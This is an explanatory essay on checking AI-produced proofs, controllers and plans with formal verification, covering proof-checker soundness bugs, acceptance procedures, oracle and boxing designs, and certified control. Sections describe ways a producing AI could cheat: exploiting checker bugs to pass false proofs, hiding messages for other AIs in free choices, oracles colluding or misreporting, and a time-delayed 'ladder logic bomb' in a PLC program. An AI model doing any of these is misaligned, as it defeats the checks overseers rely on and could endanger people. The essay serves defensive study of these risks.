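Investors are betting that AI verification will spread beyond cryptography. Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, and its rival Harmonic is valued at $1.45 billion, according to the Indian Express. Both companies began with mathematics and have moved into software. Inc. Russia reports that Harmonic's agent, Aristotle, now handles C and the chip-design language Verilog, and that chipmakers including Nvidia are testing it. Logical Intelligence, in San Francisco, has similar plans.

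Another startup, &Truth, has raised $70 million. Metz reports in The New York Times that the company hopes to verify in hours or days what takes experts years. Sun and Clark Barrett, two of CryptoProver's developers, work there, so the company has a commercial interest in their result. They have published the system and the verified ChaCha20 code, so others can check some of their claims.

Will Wilson, who runs Antithesis, a company whose software-testing product competes with formal verification, told Inc. Russia that his firm had spent millions of dollars on verification and that its own tests then found more defects in the verified code. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, whose company Proofcraft specializes in formal verification, worry that developers will feel falsely secure if AI also writes the specifications.

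## Accepting a proof from a producer that may cheat

Anyone who receives a proof from an AI should check it as carefully as a proof from an opponent. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. If training rewards whatever the checker accepts, the AI may learn to exploit a flaw in the checker, even if it intends no harm.

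### An acceptance procedure

Suppose the owner of the cold store receives a controller with a Lean proof that it keeps the air between −25 °C and −18 °C. Before installing it, the owner or a hired engineer should take these steps:

1. Read the theorem and every definition it depends on.
2. List the axioms and unproved assumptions behind the proof.
3. Rebuild the proof in an isolated environment.
4. Run it through independently written checkers.
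5. Confirm that the theorem is about the program that will run in the store.

The proof may have millions of lines, but the owner has to read only the theorem and its definitions. If the producer has defined the air temperature as a constant −20 °C, any controller satisfies the theorem. Lean also lets users change how it interprets what they write, so a theorem can look right and mean something else. The safest course is to write the theorem in advance, in a file the producer can't change. The tool comparator then checks whether the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem. Rute (2025) had proposed a comparison of this kind on Lean's discussion forum.

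Lean's editor puts blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The marks appear even if the proof relies on an unfinished earlier theorem. But Lean treats each gap as an axiom, so a command that lists a theorem's axioms reveals the gaps. Three standard axioms are harmless, and any other needs an explanation.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of axioms matters. Lean can run a calculation in compiled code, which is faster than running it in the kernel, but the proof then depends on the compiled code being correct. The security firm found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the firm could use the mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor showed its usual check marks, but the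 list contained a fourth axiom, for the compiled calculation. Rute cautions that the command that lists the axioms may have bugs, and suggests tracing them with a separate tool.

Rocq users can take similar precautions. A forum post, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, recommends automated builds that fail if a proof is unfinished or uses an axiom outside an approved list.

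The producer's description of the proof cannot replace these checks. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in the mathematical specification of libcrux, Cryspen's verified cryptographic library, and a third in a proof that the documentation presented as complete. Cryspen had just stated that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. The two companies were in an open dispute, so these claims need independent confirmation.

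Rebuilding a Lean proof runs its author's code, and malicious code could take over the owner's computer and falsify every later check. Comparator therefore builds the proof in a sandbox, closed off from the rest of the computer, and exports the result as data, which the kernel checks outside the sandbox. In July 2026, Lean fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Only code running alongside the kernel could exploit the bug, so it did not affect people who used comparator.

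Comparator is the strictest method in Lean's manual, meant for high-risk cases such as proof competitions with large prizes. Its users still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the sandbox, comparator itself and whoever wrote the theorem.

Finally, the installed program may differ from the one in the theorem because someone sent the wrong version or a compiler introduced an error. The owner can rule out the wrong version by building the program from the verified code. Compiler errors are harder to exclude. SampCert, a privacy tool that Amazon's cloud service uses, has Lean proofs, but a converter translates its Lean code into the version that runs, so Lean's developers include that converter in the trusted base. A proof about the compiled program avoids this problem but takes more work.

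### When the checker is wrong

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false statement, and a single one may be enough to "prove" every statement.

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, also accepted it.

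Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later. According to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda checked that part but had a different bug, and the disproof used an expression that triggered both. Comparator did not protect against this, according to Lean (2026), because it relied on the same kernel.

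Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week, and its latest version already had a fix. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI had seen the bug report.

AI has found other bugs of this kind. Earlier in 2026, a researcher using Claude found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, and Trail of Bits found the mismatch in Lean while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Both reported what they found, but a producer that wanted to cheat could keep a bug secret and use it.

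Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz case, notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean and Rocq. Years earlier, Makarius, an Isabelle developer, told users that they needed to rethink any work that depended on a prover of this family being completely correct.

Checking a proof with several kernels reduces the risk. Besides the official kernel, written in C++, Lean users can choose among nanoda, nanobruijn, lean4lean and others. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one has a bug. If two kernels each miss one accidental error in a thousand and their bugs are unrelated, only one error in a million gets past both.

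This calculation does not hold for a producer that searches for flaws. The producer needs one bug in each kernel and a way to exploit both in the same proof, as in the Collatz case. A second kernel makes cheating harder, but probably not a thousand times harder. Kernels may also share bugs. Lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developers had adapted the relevant part from that kernel.

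The receiver should therefore use current versions of checkers that different people wrote from scratch. Keeping the proof and rechecking it after every fix to a checker also helps, because a proof that exploited an old bug will usually fail once the bug is gone.

### What a correct proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof covers only the behavior its theorem describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. The tester had a Claude agent attack the program, first removing the theorems and documentation so that they would not discourage the agent from looking for faults. The agent ran the program about 106 million times on altered inputs.

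It found no memory errors in the verified code. It did crash the unverified code that reads archive files, using a file whose stated size was far larger than its actual size. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

The theorem also leaves open whether lean-zip makes files any smaller. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it.

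A program may also do more than the customer asked. The cold-store controller could keep the air in range and also send the owner's temperature log to a competitor, because the specification covers only the air. To prevent this, the owner could run the controller without a network connection, or add to the specification a complete list of what the program may read and send.

Timing can reveal secrets too. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It always gives the right answer, but takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are correct. Someone who can measure this precisely can find the letters one by one in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, while trying every password could take 26⁸, or about 209 billion. The specification can exclude this leak by requiring the program to take the same number of steps for every password.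 The proof then needs a processor model that includes timing.

The producer's choice among *k* valid products can also carry log₂ *k* bits of information. If a program has 40 pairs of instructions that can go in either order, it has 2⁴⁰ valid versions, enough to encode five characters. With one free yes-or-no choice per line, a proof as long as Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem could hold about 1.6 megabytes, or several novels. A malicious AI could use these choices to leave instructions for another AI or to manipulate a reader.

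### Narrowing the producer's choice

People who only need to know whether a theorem is true can have the checker report whether it accepts the proof, and never read the proof. The AI then conveys only one bit. But mathematicians who want to understand the theorem have to read the proof, and customers have to run a program to benefit from it. A trusted tool can rename variables and put instructions in a standard order, which removes some but not all of the AI's choices in how it writes the proof or program.

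In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a filter based on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it. The owner runs the AI in encrypted form, so it cannot communicate while it works. The owner then runs a checker on the encrypted answer and decrypts the answer only if it passes. If a problem has a single correct answer, such as the prime factors of 8,051 in ascending order, the AI can only give that answer or fail. If there are several correct answers, the AI can still influence the owner by choosing among them.

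Christiano tried to remove the AI's choice of proof in a follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. The owner learns only whether the AI found a proof of a given length, and the answer always arrives after exactly ten minutes, so its timing reveals nothing. The owner tries increasing lengths until the AI succeeds, then uses more yes-or-no questions to determine the proof one digit at a time, taking 0 whenever both 0 and 1 are possible. This produces the shortest proof the AI could find, and the first in order among those of that length, so the AI has not selected it. A faster version would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long.

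An AI can exploit this scheme by falsely reporting that it found nothing, which steers the owner toward a longer proof with room for a message. Christiano proposed assigning each question to a new AI and threatening to destroy any that failed, assuming that each would care most about avoiding destruction. Readers objected that the AIs might still cooperate, because each could predict that the others would reason the same way. He later added a note that the scheme doesn't work.

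Encryption also makes computation much slower, by an estimated factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 according to *FHE can't save us*. One of the essay's examples suggests an even greater slowdown, since multiplying two encrypted numbers takes about nine seconds instead of a few nanoseconds. The essay warns, too, that anyone who controlled the keys to a very capable AI would have dangerous power. Christiano considered the encryption sound and saw the test for a safe AI as the scheme's weak point. Checking a narrower product, such as a factorization, avoids that difficulty but not the slowdown.

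*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a less demanding approach, the low-bandwidth oracle, a question-answering AI that must choose from a list of answers people consider safe. The list may not contain the answer the owner needs. Splitting a question between two oracles can make the output unsafe again. If messages of up to 5 bits are safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, the full answer takes 10 bits, and each oracle could supply half of a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore allow such splitting only if the owner can verify each part before asking for the next.

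Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, is for predictions that could influence what happens. Occasionally, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system later compares it with the outcome to set the oracle's reward. If the oracle predicts a number *o* and the outcome is *F*, the reward can be −(*F* − *o*)². At all other times, the reward is 0, and the owner shuts the oracle down before reading the answer. The oracle's best strategy is to predict the average outcome when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

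This makes the oracle less accurate when people read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated predictions of company profits in which publishing a forecast changed the profit. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers. If 1 percent are hidden, it gets feedback on one question in a hundred, and the owner can't read that answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the oracle's internal model of the world, so the owner can read every real one.

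A checkable artifact is easier to reward safely than a prediction, because a checker can score it before anyone uses it. The developer can base the reward on the checker's verdict alone. The AI then gains nothing by influencing the customer, but it still gains by exploiting a bug in the checker.

### The objection from cryptography

Wei Dai, who has worked on provable security in cryptography, doubts that this kind of proof can make advanced AI safe. Cryptographers have often proved a scheme secure and later found that the proof was wrong or that it used the wrong definition of security. They still make these mistakes after decades of practice. Dai expects the safety of an AI to be much harder to define and prove, and thinks researchers will not have decades to learn how.

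Proof assistants weaken the part of this objection about faulty proofs, because they reject most of the errors that a human reader might miss. The bugs of 2026 show that they are not perfect. They also do not help when the definition of safety is wrong, and in that case a more capable AI may only satisfy the wrong definition sooner.

One reply is that people can find and repair such errors in public. The developer of HOL Zero, a small proof assistant, told a mailing list that he paid $100 for each new soundness flaw and published every one, including those he found himself. Lean's developers merged the most urgent fix for Trail of Bits' bug about three hours after the report and the rest within five days. AI could speed up the search for errors. The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks this is a very good time for AI to get better at breaking cryptography, because the world is just moving to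 new algorithms and those that survive the attacks will deserve more confidence (quoted in Willison, 2026).

This reply is convincing for widely used checkers and published standards, which many people have reason to test, but it is weaker for a single artifact. A surprising disproof of a famous conjecture attracted experts at once, but few people would look for a mistake in one warehouse's controller, and the owner might install it on the day it arrived. Public repair also takes time, and a mistake can do harm before it is fixed. The owner can replace a failed controller and the spoiled food, but if a false proof leads a developer to release a dangerous AI system, correcting the proof later may not undo the harm.

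## Synthesizing a controller instead of putting the AI in the control loop

A proof that a controller is safe has to cover the physical system it controls as well as its program. An engineer starts with a model of that system, which gives the possible next states for every state and command. The engineer also marks which states are safe. The AI then searches for a control rule and a certificate that the rule keeps the modeled system safe. If the checker finds a state where the certificate fails, the AI adds this counterexample to its data and searches again. Once a certificate passes, the engineer installs the rule.

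### A water tank

Suppose the water in a tank has to stay within one meter of a target level. Once a minute, a controller measures the error *x*, which is how many meters the level is above the target (or below it, if *x* is negative). It then sends a command *u* to a pump, which adds water if *u* is positive and removes water if *u* is negative. A minute later, the error is

*x*⁺ = *x* + *g*·*u* + *w*

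The gain *g* is the change in level per unit of command, which engineers have measured as 0.5. The disturbance *w* represents effects such as rain and leaks, and is at most 0.1 in either direction.

The AI proposes the rule *u* = −*x*, which turns the equation into *x*⁺ = 0.5*x* + *w*. If the error is at most 1 in either direction, the next error is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The level is therefore still in the safe region a minute later, and the same argument applies to every minute after that.

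The proof works for any gain *g* from 0.1 to 1.9, not just 0.5. The next error is (1 − *g*)*x* + *w*, and its size is at most |1 − *g*| + 0.1, which is no more than 1 for gains in that range. So the proof still holds if the pump is badly worn. But if someone installs a pump four times as strong, the gain is 2 and the controller overcorrects. An error of 1 can then become −1.1 after one minute and 1.2 after two.

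This tolerance is valuable because small chances of error in a model add up over time. If ε, the chance per minute that the model is wrong, is 0.0001, the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues gives only about 37 percent assurance after 10,000 minutes, or roughly a week. Keeping 99 percent assurance for that long would require ε to be about one in a million. The formula assumes that ε is an upper limit on the chance of a new failure at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the overall chance of failure in each minute, the engineer has to add up the chances, and 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 leaves no assurance. A proof that covers every gain from 0.1 to 1.9 lowers ε without any change to the controller, because fewer events can make the model wrong.

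### Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and supermartingales

The tank is unusually simple because the controller can keep the level safe from anywhere in the safe region. A cart rolling toward a wall at 10 meters per second is undamaged when it is 10 meters away, but if its brakes slow it by 2 meters per second every second, it needs 25 meters to stop. The certificate therefore has to describe a smaller region, in which the cart can still stop in time.

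A barrier function *B* describes such a region. It must be at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every unsafe state, and whenever it is at most 0, it must remain so at the next step. A system that starts safely therefore never reaches an unsafe state. For a cart with speed *v* at distance *d* from the wall, *B* = *v*²/4 − *d* works if the controller brakes fully before *B* rises above 0. For the tank, *B* = *x*² − 1 works.

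A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles down. It behaves like the energy of a ball that rolls around a bowl and gradually loses speed to friction. For a system whose state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) and whose resting point is 0, a function *V* must satisfy

*V*(0) = 0, and for every other state *V*(*x*) > 0 and ∇*V*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) < 0

The last expression is the rate at which *V* changes as the system moves, so *V* must keep falling until the system comes to rest. For a system that moves in steps, the condition is *V*(*x*⁺) < *V*(*x*). In a tank without disturbances, *V* = *x*² falls to a quarter of its value every minute. With disturbances, *V* is certain to fall only while the error is more than 0.2, so the level ends up within about 20 centimeters of the target.

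Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 that a system with such a function is stable. Later mathematicians proved that large classes of stable systems have one, but their proofs do not give a way to find one, and nobody knows a general method.

Supermartingales are the probabilistic counterparts of these functions, quantities whose expected next value is never higher than their present value, or E[*V*(*x*⁺)] ≤ *V*(*x*). Suppose *V* is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and starts at 0.02. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 2 percent. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with $2 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 2 percent chance of ever reaching $100. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $100 and average more than $2, which is impossible in fair games.

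Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, trained neural networks to serve as certificates of this kind. Each certificate gives a lower limit on the probability that a system eventually reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. The method can train a new controller, check an existing one or adjust one that fails, and the researchers tried it on three tasks. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) combines such guarantees for longer tasks. If a robot has at least a 99 percent chance of completing each of three stages from wherever the previous one ended, it completes all three with probability at least 0.99³, or about 97 percent.

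### Learning from counterexamples

*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) automated the search with two programs. A learner trains a small neural network to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at a set of sample points. A verifier then searches the whole region for a point where the network violates them. If it finds one, the learner adds that point and random points nearby to the set, then trains again. The nearby points help avoid a long series of almost identical counterexamples.

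One of Abate and colleagues' examples has two variables, with *x* changing at the rate −*x* + *xy* and *y* at the rate −*y*. The goal is a Lyapunov function that works everywhere within 100 of (0, 0). The natural first guess, *V* = *x*² + *y*², fails because it rises at a rate of 192 at the point (10, 2). Giving *y*² more weight fixes this. The function *V* = *x*² + 3,000*y*² changes at the rate 2*x*²(*y* − 1) − 6,000*y*². Since *x*² is at most 10,000 and *y* − 1 is never more than *y*²/4, the first term is at most 5,000*y*², and *V* falls whenever *y* is not 0. When *y* is 0, the rate is −2*x*², so *V* still falls except at (0, 0). Their program started from random points and found a valid function on its third attempt, after two counterexamples.

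A valid Lyapunov function does not guarantee that the system stays in the region where someone has checked the function. At the point (90, 40), *V* is falling, but *x* is growing at 3,510 and soon carries the system out of the circle. The guarantee holds only for starting points where *V* is below 10,000. These form a narrow ellipse inside the circle, and a system in the ellipse cannot leave it because *V* would have to rise. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) applies the same idea to controllers that act in steps. The method finds the lowest value of *V* among the states just outside the checked region that the system could reach in one step. If *V* starts below that value, the system can never leave the region.

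Abate and colleagues cannot guarantee that their loop will finish. In one set of tests, a network with one hidden layer of two neurons took 0.06 seconds for a region of radius 10 and 3.68 seconds for radius 100. Four of five networks with two hidden layers ran out of time at radius 100. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses a similar loop to find barrier functions, including for systems that switch between modes of operation.

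### From neural networks to controllers that a program can check

Another approach is to train a neural network and then replace it with something simpler. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) turns neural networks into decision trees, which choose a command through a series of simple tests on the state. Its algorithm, VIPER, trains a tree to imitate the network and gives extra weight to the states where a wrong command would do the most harm.

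They tested it on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 trial games, but a solver found a way for it to lose, because the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge. The researchers could fix this by adding a node with a safer move for such cases or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

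That proof depended on knowing exactly how the ball moves. A tree with 769 nodes got a perfect score on the original Atari game, but the researchers had no such model of that game, so they could prove only that small changes in the tree's input would not change its move. This check took just under 3 seconds for each of five game positions. The same check on a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the positions and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

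Their other main test was balancing a pole on a moving cart. A tree with three nodes got a perfect score, but the proof covered only the first ten time steps and used a simplified model of the motion. When the researchers tried to prove that a similar controller would bring the pole to rest, they found that neither the tree nor the original network did so. Both had learned only to keep the pole from falling, because they were scored only on that. To get a tree they could prove stable, the researchers had to train a new one from a conventional controller, and the proof held only for starting points very close to upright.

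*Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to propose certificates for systems without a controller. The transformer reads a system's equations and writes down a Lyapunov function. Training required many solved examples, which are hard to get when nobody knows how to solve the problem, so the researchers worked backward. They chose a random function and then constructed systems for which it is a Lyapunov function.

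On a test set that a conventional solver could handle, their best model found a valid function for 84 percent of the systems, with up to 50 guesses for each. Twenty-five master's students in mathematics, given half an hour for three of these problems, solved 9.33 percent. On random polynomial systems with two to five equations, a model succeeded for 10.1 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for the conventional method and 2.1 percent for the best earlier AI tool. Some of these systems probably have no Lyapunov function, so the highest possible score is unknown. The earlier AI tools were instead built to find functions that hold only in a limited region.

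The programs that checked these guesses sometimes failed to confirm a correct one. When Alfarano and colleagues gave one checker functions they knew were correct, it confirmed 82.6 percent within ten minutes and timed out on the rest. No system in the study had more than five equations.

Checking is still a bottleneck when the controller or its certificate is a neural network. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls it the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions. A common technique is to divide the region into boxes, calculate limits on the function's values in each box, and split any box where the limits are too loose to be conclusive. Dividing each variable's range into a hundred slices makes 10,000 boxes for two variables and a trillion for six. The paper reduces the number of boxes by also calculating how sharply the function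 can bend, which gives tighter limits, so fewer boxes need splitting.

This approach already works for some small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trained a neural controller to hold an iron ball at a chosen height. In a numerical evaluation, a solver confirmed that the Lyapunov conditions held throughout the region tested. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a harder problem, a neural controller for a four-rotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone's equations contain trigonometric functions, so the organizers avoided them by training another neural network to approximate the drone's motion. A proof therefore covers only the approximation, and someone still has to show how far a real drone can depart from it.

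### Industrial control programs

Factories and waterworks run much of their machinery with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that read sensors, run a program and set outputs many times a second. An international standard, IEC 61131-3, defines the languages for programming them, including the ladder diagram, which resembles a wiring diagram for electrical relays.

An AI can write PLC programs in the same kind of loop. Suppose a waterworks wants a pump to start when an operator presses a button and keep running until someone presses "stop". The specification adds that the pump must never run while a sensor near the top of the tank detects water. The AI's first program contains this line:

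```
pump := (start OR pump) AND NOT stop
```

The checker returns a counterexample in which the operator presses "start" in one cycle, the water reaches the sensor in the next, and the pump keeps running. The AI adds `AND NOT high` to the end of the line, where `high` means the sensor detects water. The program now passes, because it uses the latest sensor reading to set the pump in every cycle.

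The proof covers only the program's response to the reading. If the sensor jams, the tank can overflow while the program still satisfies its specification. If the water reaches the sensor just after the program has read it, the pump runs until the next cycle.

A deliberately harmful program calls for a more thorough check. Security researchers call malicious code hidden in a PLC program a "ladder logic bomb". For example, an AI could include a counter that makes the program ignore the sensor after a million cycles, or about 28 hours at ten cycles a second. Searching the first thousand cycles would miss the counter, but trying to prove that no cycle can ever lead from a permitted state to a forbidden one would expose it, because the proof would fail.

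Engineers have tools for such checks. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) presents one for several PLC languages, as a successor to PLCverif. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026) offers a way to test such tools on ladder diagrams. It is hard to estimate how often an AI's programs would pass these checks, because scores in Dafny or Lean are weak evidence of how an AI would do on programs that run in cycles and respond to sensors.

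### An unverified controller with a verified backup

Some controllers are too complicated to verify, or keep learning after installation. Engineers can still use such a controller if they add two simpler programs that they can verify. A monitor checks each command before it reaches the machinery, and a backup controller takes over when the monitor rejects a command. Ammann proposes certifying the behavior of all three together.

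In the tank, the rule *u* = −*x* can serve as the backup. The main controller might be a neural network that saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap. For each command from the main controller, the monitor calculates *x* + 0.5*u*, which is the next error if there is no disturbance, and accepts the command only if the result is from −0.9 to 0.9. Suppose the error is 0.8. The monitor accepts *u* = 0.2, which gives 0.9, and rejects *u* = 0.4, which gives 1. After a rejection, the backup sends *u* = −0.8, which gives 0.4. A disturbance can change the error by at most 0.1, so the level stays within a meter of the target whichever controller's command is used.

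This proof makes no assumptions about the neural network, so it would hold even if the network's commands were chosen to flood the building. But it guarantees only safety. If the network is so bad that the monitor rejects most of its commands, the tank is just as safe but the owner saves little or nothing.

The monitor and the backup rely on the same model, so a flaw in it can make both fail. Another monitor can check the model by comparing each prediction with the next measurement. Suppose someone has installed the stronger pump with a gain of 2, the error is 0.5, and the main controller sends *u* = −0.5. The model predicts an error between 0.15 and 0.35, but the actual error is around −0.5. This second monitor can detect the mismatch after one minute, while the level is still safe.

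The usual backup would be a poor choice now, because its proof fails for a gain of 2. Switching off the pump is better because, whatever the gain, disturbances then take more than four minutes to push the level out of the safe region, even in the worst case. That gives an operator a little time to respond. The backup systems that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for self-driving cars similarly depend on weaker assumptions about the surroundings than the main system does.

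A simple backup can also be disruptive. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which uses a simple sensor such as radar and a conventional control rule. Engineers can give strong assurance for it in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it may brake when there is no danger, or when the main system was about to steer around the obstacle, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision.

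Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is an intermediate safety system that acts earlier and more gently than the emergency system. Suppose the main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. The intermediate system, which uses AI but interprets the scene differently, could treat the object as a possible hazard and change lanes well before then. Nobody has to prove that the intermediate system is safe, because its only purpose is to make emergency braking less frequent. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is difficult to show how much protection such a combination adds in any particular case.

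### Why cameras and people are hard to model

A level sensor is easy to include in a proof. If its reading can be wrong by up to 5 centimeters, the rule *u* = −*x* adds at most 2.5 centimeters to the next error in the tank's level. This raises the limit from 0.6 to 0.625 meters, and the proof still works.

A camera's errors have no comparable limit, because the system can miss a pedestrian entirely rather than misjudge her position by a few centimeters. Engineers would need a mathematical description of all the images a pedestrian can produce, in any clothes, posture, light or weather. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that perception systems have to reason backward from an image to the objects that caused it, which is inherently difficult. They add that formal methods can verify small neural networks, but not networks as large as cars need.

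A monitor that relies on the same cameras and neural networks would overlook the same pedestrian, so Bloomfield and Rushby want emergency systems to have their own simple sensors. As a direction for longer-term research, they suggest that the car predict what its sensors should detect next and treat a large difference as a warning.

People are hard to model because nobody can predict their next step. A model can allow for every possible step, but this may leave the controller with few useful options. The car described earlier needs about 21 meters to stop from 50 km/h. If it has to be able to stop for anyone who might step into the road 3 meters ahead, it can travel at no more than about 14 km/h, and on a busy shopping street this limit would apply almost all the time. If the model assumes that pedestrians look before they cross, the car can go faster, but the proof no longer covers a child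 who runs into the road after a ball.

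## Certified circuits, schedules and engineering designs

An AI can finish a production plan or circuit design before anyone uses it, whereas a controller has to respond to events as they happen. The customer wants to know that the plan or design works, and often also that no better one exists.

### A plan that carries its own proof

Suppose a workshop makes *x* tables and *y* cabinets a day. A table earns $300 and a cabinet $200, so the workshop earns 3*x* + 2*y* hundred dollars. Neither number can be negative, and there are three limits:

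- *x* + *y* ≤ 4, because the workshop has bench space for four pieces;
- *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6, because a table takes one sheet of plywood, a cabinet takes three, and six sheets arrive each day;
- *x* ≤ 3, because the lathe can turn legs for only three tables.

The AI proposes three tables and one cabinet, which earn $1,100. The owner can see at once that this plan respects the limits. To show that no plan earns more, the AI adds a certificate consisting of the numbers 2, 0 and 1. The owner multiplies each limit by its number and adds the results:

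2(*x* + *y*) + *x* ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, or 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11

Every plan within the limits satisfies this inequality, so the owner knows, without looking at any other plan, that none can earn more than $1,100.

The certificate depends on the numbers the owner supplied. If the profit on a table is actually $50, the plan earns $350, but making two cabinets and no tables would earn $400. If the owner forgot that the drying room holds only three pieces, or if the lathe breaks in the morning, the workshop cannot carry out the plan. The AI can quickly produce a new plan and certificate, but only after someone notices the problem.

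### Bounds for larger problems

The same method works with thousands of products and limits. The certificate has one nonnegative multiplier per limit. If the weighted sum of the left-hand sides is at least as large as the earnings for every possible plan, the weighted sum of the right-hand sides is an upper bound on what any plan can earn. For these problems, called linear programs, a theorem guarantees that if a best plan exists, some set of multipliers proves it is the best.

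Imperfect multipliers are still useful. If a plan earns $1,000 and the multipliers give a proven upper bound of $1,100, the plan earns at most about 9 percent less than the best possible plan. Without a bound, a customer can only compare a plan with earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its routing efficiency by 10.4 percent, which saves more than 15,000 kilometers a year. The company can measure that saving but can't tell from it how much shorter the routes could still become.

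Certificates are more complicated when quantities must be whole numbers. If a driver has seven hours and each delivery takes two, dividing gives an upper bound of 3.5 deliveries. The driver can't make half a delivery, so the checker may round this down to 3. Larger problems need many such steps, or a separate proof for each of several cases.

Most optimizers calculate with a limited number of digits, so rounding can also make the bounds they report slightly wrong. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) shows how to remove this risk. The work needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n*^ω, and nobody knows the smallest possible ω. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote a program that looks for upper bounds on ω, with each version running for about five hours. The researchers then rounded the solution to exact fractions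 and recalculated the bound from those, replacing every logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction. Rounding errors during the search therefore cannot make the final bound false.

### Proof logs from solvers

Many scheduling problems consist of yes-or-no decisions. A satisfiability solver looks for a set of decisions that meets every condition. Anyone can check a set it finds, but if it reports that none exists, there is nothing to check unless it also supplies a proof.

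Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a proof with four conditions, which could be the rules for the workshop's Saturday shift:

1. Anna or Ben works.
2. Ben does not work without Anna.
3. Anna does not work without Ben.
4. Anna and Ben do not both work.

The solver's log needs only two more lines:

5. Anna works (from 1 and 2).
6. Contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4).

To check line 5, a program assumes that Anna does not work. Rule 1 then requires Ben to work, but rule 2 forbids it. For line 6, Anna works, so rule 3 requires Ben to work, but rule 4 forbids it. The log lists the rules to use, in order, so the checker doesn't need to search and can be a small program.

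A log can also prove that a schedule is the best possible. If the solver finds a roster with 40 paid hours, it adds a limit of 39 and proves that no roster meets it.

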